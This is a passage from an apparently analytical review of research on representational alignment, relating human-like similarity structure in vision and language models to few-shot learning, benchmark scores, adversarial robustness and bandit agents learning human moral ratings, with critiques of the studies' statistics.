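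The theory concerns triplets, but performance was generally most strongly related to the Pearson score, which also uses the sizes of the human ratings. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that those sizes carry useful information and that the theory would have to be extended to account for it.

Model families may explain the left arm of the U better. The BEiT image networks combined very low alignment with high few-shot performance. The full list of 491 models contains only four of them, but the low-alignment group has only five members, so they could make up most of it. Almost all the MobileNets, which are small networks for phones, had low to medium alignment and poor few-shot performance. Almost all the NFNets had high alignment and medium to high few-shot performance. Three such clusters could produce a rough U on their own, for reasons unrelated to noisy channels.

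Within model families, alignment and few-shot performance sometimes changed independently. Deeper ResNets, a standard type of image network, were more aligned but no better at few-shot learning. In a later version, ResNet-RS, depth improved few-shot learning but not alignment. VGG networks with batch normalisation, which stabilises training, were less aligned and slightly better at few-shot learning than those without it. Other changes seemed to raise both, including distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, and training first on a larger version of ImageNet.

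Each of these observations is based on few models, but they compare more similar models than the overall correlation does. They are what one would expect if alignment and few-shot performance share some causes but neither causes the other.

### Better classifiers are not always more human-like

The 2023 study was partly a response to reports that accurate models could have low alignment scores. One such report, *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), compared models' choices with 1.46 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures of objects. A model's choice was the picture outside the pair with the most similar representations. Guessing would match people 33% of the time, and no model could exceed about 67% because people disagree with one another.

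Agreement with people correlated at only 0.099 with ImageNet accuracy. Larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently more aligned. Networks with different designs and the same training objective varied considerably in accuracy but little in alignment. Alignment varied substantially among networks with the same design but different training objectives.

Among methods that learn without labels, closer agreement with people again did not go with better task performance. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn partly by telling different pictures apart, agreed with people more than three methods that only match altered copies of the same picture, but those three were better at classifying ImageNet images.

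One control rules out the odd-one-out format as the reason for the weak correlation. The researchers built a second set of triplets from CIFAR-100's official broad groups, so the correct answer depended on the taxonomy rather than on human judgments. ImageNet accuracy was highly correlated with performance on these triplets. Better classifiers therefore grouped objects better by category, but this did not bring them closer to human choices, which also depend on other properties. Alignment was good for concepts related to food and animals, for example, and poor for those related to sport and royalty.

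Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that their U-shaped relationship resolves such conflicting findings, because a straight line fitted to U-shaped data can be flat. The controlled comparisons suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many changes that make a network more accurate do little to make it more human-like.

The relation is clearer when models are compared with brain recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) evaluated over 600 vision models on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. It measured alignment by how well a weighted sum of a network's activations predicted brain responses to new pictures, after allowing for noise in the recordings. Among models trained to classify photographs from ImageNet or Ecoset, more accurate models had higher average alignment, but the relation flattened among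 the most accurate ones.

Most of these models came from a collection that systematically varied the amount of training data, network size and computing power, so the comparison includes networks trained on very little data. Alignment differed considerably between network designs when data was scarce, but converged towards similar levels as data increased. Much of the relation between accuracy and alignment therefore comes from the difference between poorly and well trained networks, and is little help in choosing between two good ones. Further training on brain recordings raised alignment but slightly lowered accuracy.

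### Training on eight broad classes

All the comparisons so far use models that differ in many ways at once. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) varied only the labels. They trained every network of a given design on the same million or so ImageNet pictures with the same settings. Some networks learned the original 1,000 categories, and others learned between 2 and 64 broad classes.

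To create the broad classes, the researchers ran all the pictures through an existing network, such as CLIP, which had learned from pictures and their captions. They found the main directions in which the network's representations varied and split the pictures at the median of each, so three splits give eight classes. With CLIP, the first split mostly separates natural objects from manufactured ones.

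Networks with as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network's alignment with recordings from high-level visual areas in people and monkeys. They clearly exceeded its alignment with human similarity judgements of 1,854 kinds of object. The eight-class network also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP. Even networks trained on only 10,000 pictures with broad labels matched human judgements more closely than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The advantage also appeared in three newer network designs, though these were tested with only one network per condition.

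Alignment depended on how the pictures were divided into classes. Splitting them by raw pixel values, which mainly reflect colour and brightness, produced networks less aligned with high-level visual areas than an untrained network. Eight handmade classes worked well, though slightly less well than those from CLIP. Each handmade class was a combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.

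These results are evidence against treating an alignment score as a general measure of what a network can do. A label carries at most 3 bits of information about a picture when there are eight classes, and at most about 10 bits when there are 1,000. Training on eight classes does little to reward a network for distinguishing a beagle from a terrier, yet the eight-class network has the higher alignment score. Accuracy did not track alignment either. Networks with the same number of classes but labels from different sources had similar alignment, even though their accuracy on their own tasks differed widely.

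The choice of objects may favour the broad classes, because most pairs among the 1,854 objects are very different things, such as an animal and a vehicle. The choice of objects also favoured the category-only models of Nili and colleagues. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network was closer to people for 82% of individual objects, but they compared each object with all 1,853 others, most of which belong to different groups. Scoring the networks only on animals, or only on tools, would show whether their finer similarities are also human-like.

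When the researchers reduced both kinds of network to their few main directions of variation, the broad-class network remained more aligned than the 1,000-class one from the third direction onwards. The broad-class networks are therefore not simply less detailed versions of the 1,000-class one.

The study did not test few-shot learning. Kernel-target fit implies that the eight-class network should need fewer examples than the 1,000-class network to learn to distinguish broad groups, but more to learn to distinguish similar animals. CIFAR-100 would allow a direct test because each picture has both a broad and a specific label. If the prediction is correct, the same increase in alignment would improve few-shot learning of broad groups and worsen it for similar animals.

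### Language models and six benchmarks

Studdiford and colleagues compared human alignment with benchmark scores for their 77 language models. They asked each model 35,000 written questions about which of two everyday objects was more similar to a third, drawing on a set of 128 objects. They built a 30-dimensional map of the objects from each model's answers, then used a Procrustes fit to measure how much of the variation in a human map the model's map explained.

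The correlation between alignment and performance was highest for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, at 0.74, and lowest for MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story, at 0.36. It was 0.71 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 0.68 for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 0.61 for mathematics. The correlation for the sixth benchmark, the science test GPQA, was also between 0.36 and 0.74.

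These correlations are much higher than those for image models, but this may be partly because of how the researchers measured alignment. A model had to read a question, choose one of two items and reply with only its name. A model that understands the objects but often ignores the instruction will give erratic answers and appear less human-like. Base models are especially likely to ignore the instruction. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of alignment in the study, which is consistent with this explanation.

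The published figures allow a rough check. BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval correlate at 0.44. If all three correlations came from the same models, adjusting for IFEval would lower the correlation between alignment and BIG-Bench Hard only slightly, from 0.74 to a partial correlation of 0.67. The ability to follow instructions, as IFEval measures it, therefore explains little of the relation. But IFEval may be an imperfect measure of the ability to answer this particular kind of question, in which case the adjustment removes too little.

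Model size does not explain the relation either. The number of parameters correlated at 0.45 with alignment. Regardless of how parameter count correlates with BIG-Bench Hard scores, adjusting for it would leave a partial correlation of at least 0.66 between alignment and those scores. Training data quality remains a plausible common cause, which Studdiford and colleagues could not measure because developers publish too little about their data. Many of the 77 models also belong to the same families, which further weakens the evidence.

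OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a reported score of 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but some open models with much lower scores were more aligned with people. FastText, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, also had notably high alignment, although it cannot answer benchmark questions at all. A human-like representation of everyday objects is therefore not enough for a model to perform well on these benchmarks, and a model can score highly without having the most human-like representation.

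### Robustness to deliberate attacks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths reported that aligned models were also more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. They tested this on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs. Security researchers more often study images that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 vision models against pictures of this second kind. They used AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods, which could change the brightness values in a picture by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step out of 255. They compared the models' accuracy under attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests. Some of these benchmarks compare a model with brain recordings, some compare it with human behaviour,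 and others are engineering tests such as recognising distorted pictures.

Average similarity to brain recordings explained up to 13% of the variance in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% of the variance in robustness to the weakest attack and was not significantly related to robustness to the stronger ones. The average score on the engineering tests explained up to 27% of the variance.

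The averages combined benchmarks whose correlations with robustness ranged from negative to strongly positive. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness to the two stronger attacks. The best predictors included measures of how well a model matched the responses of early visual areas to textures, and of how often it classified an object by its shape when shape and texture conflicted.

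There are 318 correlations, one for each combination of benchmark and attack strength. About 16 would be significant by chance alone, so the result for any single benchmark needs confirmation on new models. Several of the strongest predictors concern texture and shape, and together they are more persuasive than any one of them.

The selection of models may also have affected the result. Brain-Score listed 434 models, but most were private, withdrawn or unusable. Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven models with a first stage designed to imitate the brain's primary visual area, because AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work had found such models unusually robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that this work overestimated their robustness because it used weaker attacks, but including the models might have strengthened the correlation.

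### Why the results differ

Several of these studies change one part of the comparison while keeping the rest the same, which helps explain why they disagree.

Changing only what models are compared with can reverse a result. Hoak and colleagues used the same models and attacks for every comparison, but the correlation between alignment and robustness was negative for some alignment benchmarks and strongly positive for others. Mehta and Bonner found that training greatly affected similarity to high-level visual areas, but that the untrained network was the most aligned with the primary visual area of monkeys. Which model is more brain-like may therefore depend on the brain area.

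The measured relationship also depends on how researchers compare a model with the reference. Gokce and colleagues reweighted a network's activations to test whether they contained the information needed to predict brain responses. Muttenthaler and colleagues' odd-one-out test used the network's similarities between objects without reweighting. As a network becomes more accurate, it can gain information without its similarities becoming more like people's. But reweighting did not fully remove the difference between the two studies' results. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to human choices, the correlation between alignment and ImageNet accuracy rose only from 0.099 to 0.222.

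How well alignment predicts performance also depends on the task. For language models, one set of alignment scores had correlations with performance from 0.36 to 0.74, depending on the benchmark. Another set predicted one-shot learning much better for natural photographs than for handwritten digits. ImageNet accuracy measures performance on a task the network has already mastered, so alignment could be weakly related to it but more strongly related to learning new categories.

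Differences in the range of models tested probably explain most of the apparent conflict over accuracy. Gokce and colleagues included many weak networks and found a clear relation between accuracy and alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost none, but they compared mostly well-trained models, and any correlation would be weaker across that narrower range. Within their smaller group of models trained on captioned pictures, the more accurate models were less aligned.

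## Agents that learn human moral judgements by trial and error

The tasks in the previous section have correct answers that do not depend on anybody's values. Wynn and colleagues tested whether representational alignment also helps when the answers are moral ratings. They presented the final version of their work at NeurIPS in 2024, and the newest models in it, from mid-2024, are more than two years older than today's. In these experiments, "learning human values" means only that an agent learns which actions in a set people rated highly.

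### The task

The agents face a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each option gives a random reward around an average that the agent does not know, and the agent has to find the best options while collecting as much reward as it can. In this task, each option is an action, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and its average reward is its human rating. At each step the agent sees ten randomly chosen actions and picks one. It receives that action's rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, then updates its predictions. Because the ten actions keep changing, the agent cannot just find one good action and repeat it.

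An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward may never find out that it has underestimated another. Thompson sampling reduces this risk. For each action, the agent draws a random value from its probability distribution over possible rewards, then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose the distributions for two actions are bell curves, one with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, the other with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 20. The second action has the higher draw about 23% of the time, so the agent keeps trying it until further results make a higher draw unlikely. When the options are moral and immoral acts, some of these trials do harm, which is why Wynn and colleagues also measure how safely an agent explores.

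Each agent's kernel is fixed, so feedback changes the rewards the agent predicts but not the similarities it uses to predict them. One representational alignment score therefore describes the agent for the whole run. Developers often reuse a model's representations like this, without updating them.

### Scrambling the similarities

Wynn and colleagues first tried the task on 50 invented actions with moral scores between −3 and 3, and built the agent's kernel from these scores. The first version of the paper defines the similarity of two actions as 6 minus the difference between their scores. Equally moral actions therefore have a similarity of 6, and the best and worst possible actions have a similarity of 0.

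The researchers lowered an agent's alignment by replacing the scores of anywhere from none to all of the 50 actions with random numbers and rebuilding the kernel. The rewards stayed the same. A run ended when the agent had chosen the most moral action available five times in a row. The table gives the Spearman correlations between alignment and three outcomes over more than 2,300 runs. Support vector regression is another method that predicts from similarities, but it ignores small errors.

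| Type of agent | Mean reward | Immoral actions | Steps until the agent had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.75 | −0.80 | −0.74 |
| Kernel regression | 0.71 | −0.75 | −0.72 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.61 |

Each run has a newly scrambled kernel, so it is reasonable to count runs as observations here. The scrambling is also random, so the results show that damaging the similarities causes these agents to learn more slowly and do more harm.

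However, the similarities come from the scores that the agent has to learn. If the similarities among three actions are 4, 3 and 1, the differences between their scores must be 2, 3 and 5, so anyone who knows two of the scores can work out the third. If the scores are spread evenly over the scale, the kernel-target fit is about 0.95. The simulation therefore shows that an agent learns faster when its kernel already contains most of the information it has to learn, but it does not show that human similarity judgements contain that information.

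The scrambled kernels' errors also differ from a real model's. Replacing 25 of the 50 scores leaves only 300 of the 1,225 pairs intact and lowers the alignment score to about 0.3. But those 300 similarities are exactly right, so the agent can still generalize well among half the actions. A language model with the same score is more likely to get nearly all the similarities somewhat wrong.

Wynn and colleagues compared the agents with a baseline that uses Thompson sampling but has no kernel, so it learns about each action separately. Well-aligned agents did better than the baseline, but agents below some level of alignment did worse, so relying on poor similarity judgements can be less effective than learning about each action separately.

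The exact break-even point is hard to interpret because the baseline gets less informative feedback. It learns only whether each action succeeded or failed, and the chance of success is about 95% for an action with a score of 3 and 88% for one with a score of 2. Telling these two actions apart takes roughly 15 times as many tries with this feedback as with the numerical rewards that the other agents receive. With equally informative feedback, the baseline would be harder to beat, and the break-even point would probably be at a higher level of alignment.

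### From "necessary" to "helpful"

The first version of the paper, from 2023, contained only an earlier form of this simulation, with 100 actions, two types of agent and 4,500 runs for each type. The correlations between alignment and reward were weaker, at 0.48 for support vector regression and 0.37 for kernel regression. Wynn and colleagues nevertheless proposed that representational alignment was "a necessary condition for value alignment". In the final version, which has much more evidence, they call it "helpful (although not sufficient)".

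The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The baseline has no representation of similarity, yet it can learn which actions are best with enough tries. In the first version, agents with an alignment of only about 0.35 also clearly outperformed the baseline.

The final version still predicts that misaligned representations will limit how value-aligned agents can become in more complex settings. The simulation does not test this, because it measures how quickly agents learn and how much harm they do while learning. To test it, researchers would have to train misaligned agents until more feedback stopped improving their performance, then check whether they still performed worse than aligned agents.

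### Fifty everyday actions

For the experiments with human ratings, Wynn and colleagues randomly chose 50 descriptions from the justice section of ETHICS, a public dataset of moral scenarios, and rewrote them as actions. Many are small acts of unfairness or unreasonable demands, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride or demanding that the driver buy the passenger dinner. Others are harmless, such as paying for a cup of coffee, or considerate, such as no longer bringing wine to the house of a friend who is a recovering alcoholic.

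None of the 50 actions involves injuring anyone, so the experiments do not test the most serious part of the robot example, which is whether an agent that has learned about petty theft will avoid hurting people. The wording may also make the task easier than it looks. Twenty-three of the descriptions begin with "Refuse" or "Demand", and most of these seem to describe unreasonable behaviour. A model that judged sentences similar by their first verb would group many of the bad actions together without understanding fairness. Rewriting the descriptions so that good and bad actions used the same verbs would show how much the wording matters.

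Four hundred people provided the ratings. Half rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each person rated 140 pairs, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other 200 people each rated the actions on one of ten qualities, also from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each quality. The qualities were morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on popularity, and effect on social status. Wynn and colleagues call all ten "human values", although difficulty is not a value in the ordinary sense. They averaged the ratings for each action and each pair.

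The agents' kernels came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, and the researchers calculated similarities from the distances between the vectors for the action descriptions. The other four were versions of GPT, which rated pairs of actions directly. The prompt asked these models how "related" the two actions were, while the human survey asked how similar they were. Stealing a wallet and returning one are closely related but not very similar, so the difference in wording may have lowered the GPT models' alignment scores.

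Alignment with the human ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. GPT-4 scored highest, followed by GPT-4o at 0.36, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.15. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of alignment between 0.40 and 1, the range a developer training a model to be more human-like would hope to reach.

### Learning on 25 actions and choosing among 25 others

Each run had two phases. In the first, the agent had 1,000 steps to learn from feedback on 25 of the actions. In the second, it stopped learning and chose among the other 25, so its success depended entirely on how well it generalized. Wynn and colleagues ran each kernel 100 times and measured the mean reward and the number of bad actions, which they defined as those rated below 50.

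The table gives the correlations between a kernel's alignment with people and these outcomes. The p-values were recalculated with each kernel counted as one observation.

| Quality to be learned | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on unseen actions | p for unseen actions, with 20 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.004 |
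| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.31 |

For eight of the ten qualities, alignment was more strongly related to reward on unseen actions than to reward while learning, probably because the agents had plenty of feedback while learning. With 1,000 steps and 25 actions, an agent can try each action about 40 times, and one try is almost enough to learn an action's rating because an error of 1 point is tiny on a 100-point scale. Most agents should therefore need their similarities only at the beginning of learning, but they must rely on them entirely for unseen actions. Comparing rewards over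 the first 20 or 30 steps would better measure how much alignment helps an agent learn from scarce feedback.

### Twenty kernels or 2,000 runs

Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of their correlations. None of the correlations in the table above could reach that level with one observation per kernel. With 20 kernels, a correlation must be about 0.44 for a p-value of 0.05, and about 0.76 for a p-value of 0.0001. A correlation of 0.13 would need about 900 observations to reach 0.0001. The tests probably counted every run as a separate observation, which would give 2,000 observations from 20 kernels with 100 runs each.

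The study's design also suggests this. Two further alignment scores each use only part of the similarity matrix. One uses the similarities among the 25 learning actions, and the other uses those between learning actions and unseen ones. Wynn and colleagues split the actions differently from run to run, so these partial scores can differ between two runs of the same kernel.

Counting every run as a separate observation overstates the evidence. When each of the 20 kernels counts as one observation, the correlation of 0.36 between alignment and moral reward while learning has a p-value of about 0.12, and the correlation of 0.63 for unseen actions has a p-value of about 0.003. None of the ten correlations with reward while learning is significant. Six of the ten for unseen actions are significant, and five remain so after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for ten tests.

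These recalculated p-values could be too high. If 0.36 is a correlation across individual runs, random differences between runs of the same kernel have weakened it, and the correlation across the kernels' average rewards would be higher. For example, if those differences made up half the variation in reward, the correlation across averages would be about 0.51, with a p-value of 0.02. Correlating the 20 averages directly would show whether the p-values are too high.

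However, even 20 may overstate the number of independent kernels, since they come from about eight families. Four models trained on paraphrases have alignments between 0.26 and 0.32. Four general-purpose models from the same software library have alignments between 0.20 and 0.23, and three models trained to match questions with answers have alignments between 0.06 and 0.20. If the paraphrase models also earned the highest rewards, the reason might be their alignment or something else about their training.

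The results for the ten qualities are also not independent, because they share the same kernels and the same 50 actions, and people who rate an action as honest probably also tend to rate it as fair and moral. The result for unseen moral actions is still fairly strong evidence that alignment is related to performance across these 20 kernels. The evidence that alignment increases reward during the learning phase is much weaker.

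### Difficulty and mild wrongs

More aligned kernels did worse at finding difficult actions among the unseen ones, with a correlation of −0.24. Wynn and colleagues say that this relation is not significant, which is true with 20 observations, but it would be highly significant with 2,000. A correlation of 0.13 cannot be significant if −0.24 is not significant under the same test, so either the negative result is a real exception or most of the correlations for the learning phase are also insignificant.

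Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities to be part of a shared human representation. But when they gave the agent the human similarity matrix, its average reward for difficulty on unseen actions was 66, compared with 43 when it used a kernel based on description length. This 24-point advantage was the fourth largest among the ten qualities and larger than the one for morality. Human similarity judgements therefore seem to contain information about difficulty. A more likely explanation for the negative correlation is that some language models were more human-like in ways that did not include the information needed to judge difficulty.

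More aligned agents took more bad actions while learning about morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. This appears to contradict the claim that alignment makes exploration safer. Wynn and colleagues reply that these agents also earned higher rewards. They found that the more aligned agents took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0.

A simple count of bad actions hides this difference. Suppose that in 1,000 steps one agent takes 60 actions rated 45, another takes 40 actions rated 5, and each agent's other actions average 80. The first agent takes more bad actions, but its mean reward is higher (77.9 against 77.0), and most people would consider it safer.

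The reply is plausible, but the higher mean reward is weak support for it. An agent can raise its mean by choosing better good actions while doing just as much serious harm. Counting actions below several thresholds, such as 10, 25 and 50, would show whether severe acts became rarer as alignment increased. With 20 kernels as the unit of analysis, none of the four positive correlations is significant, so they may also be due to chance. For morality, the correlation with bad actions is 0.14 when alignment is measured over the whole similarity matrix but −0.12 when it is measured over the similarities among the learning actions.

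### Similarities based on text length

If human similarities are useful because they fit human values, they should lose their advantage on an arbitrary task. Wynn and colleagues tested this with a reward that depended only on the number of characters in an action's description, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They also built a kernel in which two actions were more similar the closer their descriptions were in length. The table shows the results for each combination of kernel and reward.

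| Reward | Kernel | Mean reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Mean reward on unseen actions | Bad unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

During learning, each kernel did better than the other on its own task. The human kernel was much better for morality, and Wynn and colleagues found the same for the other nine qualities. This is good evidence that the human kernel is not simply easier to learn with regardless of the task.

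With the human kernel, the agent learned the length task fairly well. With the length kernel, it apparently learned almost nothing about morality, even though it had 1,000 steps to memorize 25 ratings. This is probably because the length kernel treats most actions as similar. The longest description has about 140 characters, so actions with descriptions of 60 and 80 characters get a similarity of 120 out of 140. If the agent smooths its predictions, a penalty for one action then spreads to nearly all the others. A human kernel that gives most pairs lower similarities would let the agent learn about each action separately.

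The experiment therefore changes both which actions are similar and how similar actions are overall. An alignment score based on correlation depends only on the first. Researchers could separate the two by giving both kernels the same similarity values in different orders.

The results for unseen actions are harder to explain. On the length task, agents using the length kernel did slightly worse than agents using the human kernel, and both took bad actions about half the time. But the length kernel contains almost complete information about the reward, as the unscrambled kernels do in the simulation. Kernel regression with such a kernel interpolates linearly between the lengths it was trained on, so it should predict the rewards for unseen lengths almost exactly. Wynn and colleagues found that the length kernel was very sensitive to how the actions were divided into seen and unseen, and failed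 badly in a few runs. They report that in additional runs it typically matched or beat the human kernel. The failures suggest that an agent's success on unseen actions also depends on something other than its similarities, perhaps on which actions it happened to try while learning.

### Moving a model's kernel towards the human one

Language models differ in size, design and training data as well as in alignment. To hold these differences fixed, Wynn and colleagues took each model's kernel and gradually mixed it with the human one:

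new similarity = (1 − w) × model's similarity + w × human similarity.

The agent uses the model's own kernel at w = 0 and the human kernel at w = 1. Every model's performance improved on all the measures as w increased. Because each model was compared only with altered versions of itself, differences in model family or training data cannot explain the improvement.

The mixtures also fill the gap between correlations of 0.40 and 1. If the similarities in the two kernels are equally spread and have a correlation of ρ, a half-and-half mixture has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the human kernel. The correlation would rise from 0.06 to about 0.73 for the least aligned models and from 0.40 to about 0.84 for GPT-4.

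The mixtures show that replacing a model's similarities with human ones helps these agents, but they don't show which part of the human data is responsible. As w increases, the agent gets more human information about all 50 actions, including how the unseen ones relate to those it has learned about. An agent in the real world would not have human ratings for an action that nobody anticipated. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the agents improve because they become more human-like in general or because the human ratings contain specific information about right and wrong.

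### Whether similarity ratings already contain moral judgement

The survey asked people how similar two actions were but did not say in what respect. If people rated stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar because both are wrong, the human kernel already contains part of the moral judgements the agent has to learn. The simulated kernels contain nearly all of them. The same problem affects the candy example, where a robot that could only tell thefts from honest acts had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with its user.

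Studies of how people compare actions suggest that evaluation plays a large part. In *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022) showed participants three-second videos of everyday activities such as eating, driving and fighting. Participants arranged the videos in a circle so that similar ones were close together, without being told what to base their judgements on. Social and emotional features, such as how pleasant the scene was and how many people it involved, explained more of the variation in these arrangements than any other group of features. On their own, they explained over twice as much as either visual features or features of the action itself, such as its category and the body parts involved, in a first experiment with 152 videos, and six times as much in a second with 65 videos. Pleasantness and emotional intensity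 contributed the most.

*How people explain their own and others' behavior* describes a similar pattern in a task where participants sorted behaviours into piles by similarity. Two behaviours of the same type, such as two actions or two emotions, ended up close together when both were positive or both were negative.

Something can be negative without being morally wrong, as an illness is, and most of the videos showed ordinary activities rather than moral choices. But the actions in Wynn and colleagues' survey come from a dataset about justice, so fairness is probably one of the most noticeable differences between them, and the similarity ratings likely reflect some moral judgement. The ratings must also reflect other things if the human kernel helps agents learn about difficulty too.

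This overlap is acceptable if the aim is only to build agents that learn values quickly, since people's sense of which acts are alike may be useful because it reflects what they care about. But it changes how to interpret the correlation. A model that matches people's similarity judgements about animals and furniture might not learn moral ratings any faster, because those judgements may contain no information about right and wrong.

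Variance partitioning, which Dima and colleagues used, could help to separate the moral part. Researchers would predict the human similarities from two sets of differences between actions, one in moral rating and the other in descriptive features such as who is involved, where the action takes place and what objects it requires. Suppose both sets together explain 50% of the variation in similarity, moral differences alone explain 35%, and descriptive differences alone explain 30%. Moral differences then add 20 percentage points that descriptive ones cannot explain, and descriptive differences add 15. Either set could explain the remaining 15 points. Testing the predictions on new data, as Dima and colleagues did, prevents the larger set from appearing better just because it has more features.

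The existing data would allow part of this analysis, because Wynn and colleagues collected both moral and similarity ratings for the same 50 actions, from separate groups of people. Researchers could remove whatever the moral ratings predict from the human similarity ratings, then measure each language model's alignment with the remainder. If this alignment no longer predicted reward on unseen moral actions, the moral content of the similarity ratings would probably explain the original correlation. If it still predicted reward, some other aspect of human-like representations would be helping.

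New ratings would provide a more direct test. One group of people could judge how similar the actions are in what physically happens, ignoring right and wrong, and another could judge only their moral similarity. Researchers would then give agents the kernel from each group in turn, with the same feedback and the same set of similarity values. People may find it hard to ignore right and wrong completely, so researchers would need to check the descriptive ratings with the same variance partitioning. If an agent learned morality well from a truly descriptive kernel, that would be much stronger evidence that sharing people's general view of the world helps an agent learn their values.

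## Representations and values in language models

A language model given the action "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" already has a good deal of information about stealing, whereas a kernel-based bandit agent has only the action's similarity to other actions and the rewards those actions have earned. In an appendix, Wynn and colleagues report a small test of nine chat models: three versions of GPT-4, four models from Meta's Llama 3 series and two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

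The 50 actions and their human ratings were the same as before. At each step the model received a list of the actions it had already tried, with their rewards, and chose one of ten new options. The prompt was to help a hypothetical person get the maximum reward, and it did not mention morality. Alignment with human similarity judgements had a correlation of only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions.

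These weak correlations are largely a ceiling effect. The worst model averaged 2.9 immoral actions and most averaged fewer than one, so the models' behaviour hardly differed and alignment had little to predict. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training to conform to human preferences. Another 28 language models without chat training refused to answer, which removed the models most likely to behave differently.

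The task also can't show why a model chose well, because the most moral actions always earned the highest rewards. A model that only maximized reward would choose the same actions as one that avoided wrongdoing regardless of reward. Giving the highest rewards to the least moral actions would distinguish the two. Giving them to actions with long descriptions, as in the control experiment with kernels, would test how well the models learn when their moral knowledge doesn't help.

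### Nine alignment scores behind a small p-value

Wynn and colleagues also asked each chat model to rate the morality of the actions, and calculated the squared difference between each rating and the human one. More aligned models tended to have smaller differences (correlation −0.149, p = 0.0016). That p-value fits 450 observations, or nine models times 50 actions. But all 50 differences from one model share a single alignment score, so the data contain only nine alignment scores. With nine observations, a correlation of −0.149 has a p-value of about 0.70 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.74 to 0.57. The p-values for reward and immoral actions (0.013 and below 0.0001) likewise imply about 600 observations each.

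As with the kernels, a correlation across the nine models' averages could be stronger than −0.149, but it would have to reach about 0.67 in magnitude to be significant. The nine models also come from only three families.

Another problem is that the GPT models' alignment scores are based on ratings too, so both quantities in the correlation are numerical answers to survey questions. A model that uses rating scales much as people do could score well on both, regardless of its internal representations.

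### Training a model on one value at a time

A more informative test needs outcomes that vary. Liu and colleagues produced varied outcomes by training models to follow particular values and measuring the effect on other values. They selected 66 values from the 211 principles in a document that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work when the user hopes for praise, and avoiding unnecessary padding.

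The study trained four pretrained networks, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Direct preference optimization used 4,000 pairs of responses per value and taught the model to favour the response that followed the value more closely. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 example conversations in which the assistant followed the value. Existing preference data covered only 49 of the 66 values well enough for training, so the main comparison trains on those 49 and tests on all 66.

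The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Another language model judged how closely each response followed a given value, and the average judgement gave a score a between 0 and 1. If training changed the score to a′, the effect was

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) for an increase, and (a′ − a)/a for a decrease.

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on respect for a user's choices. If training on honesty raises the score to 0.70, the model has closed a quarter of the gap to 1, and the effect is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, and the effect is −0.25.

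Each combination of network and training method produced a 49 by 66 table of such effects. For the smaller Qwen network with preference training, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33. The effects on other values averaged 0.18 in absolute size, and the largest loss was 0.79. Training for one value therefore moved the other values, on average, more than half as far as the intended one.

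The results in the table depend heavily on how one language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, interprets the values. It labelled the preference pairs, wrote the example conversations, generated the scenarios and judged the responses. If it misinterpreted a value, the same error could have affected both training and testing.

### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues compared five ways to turn a value into a vector before any training on that value:

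- the text embedding of a short description of the value;
- the average difference between the text embeddings of responses that follow the value and responses that go against it;
- the persona vector, which is the same kind of difference calculated from the model's own activations;
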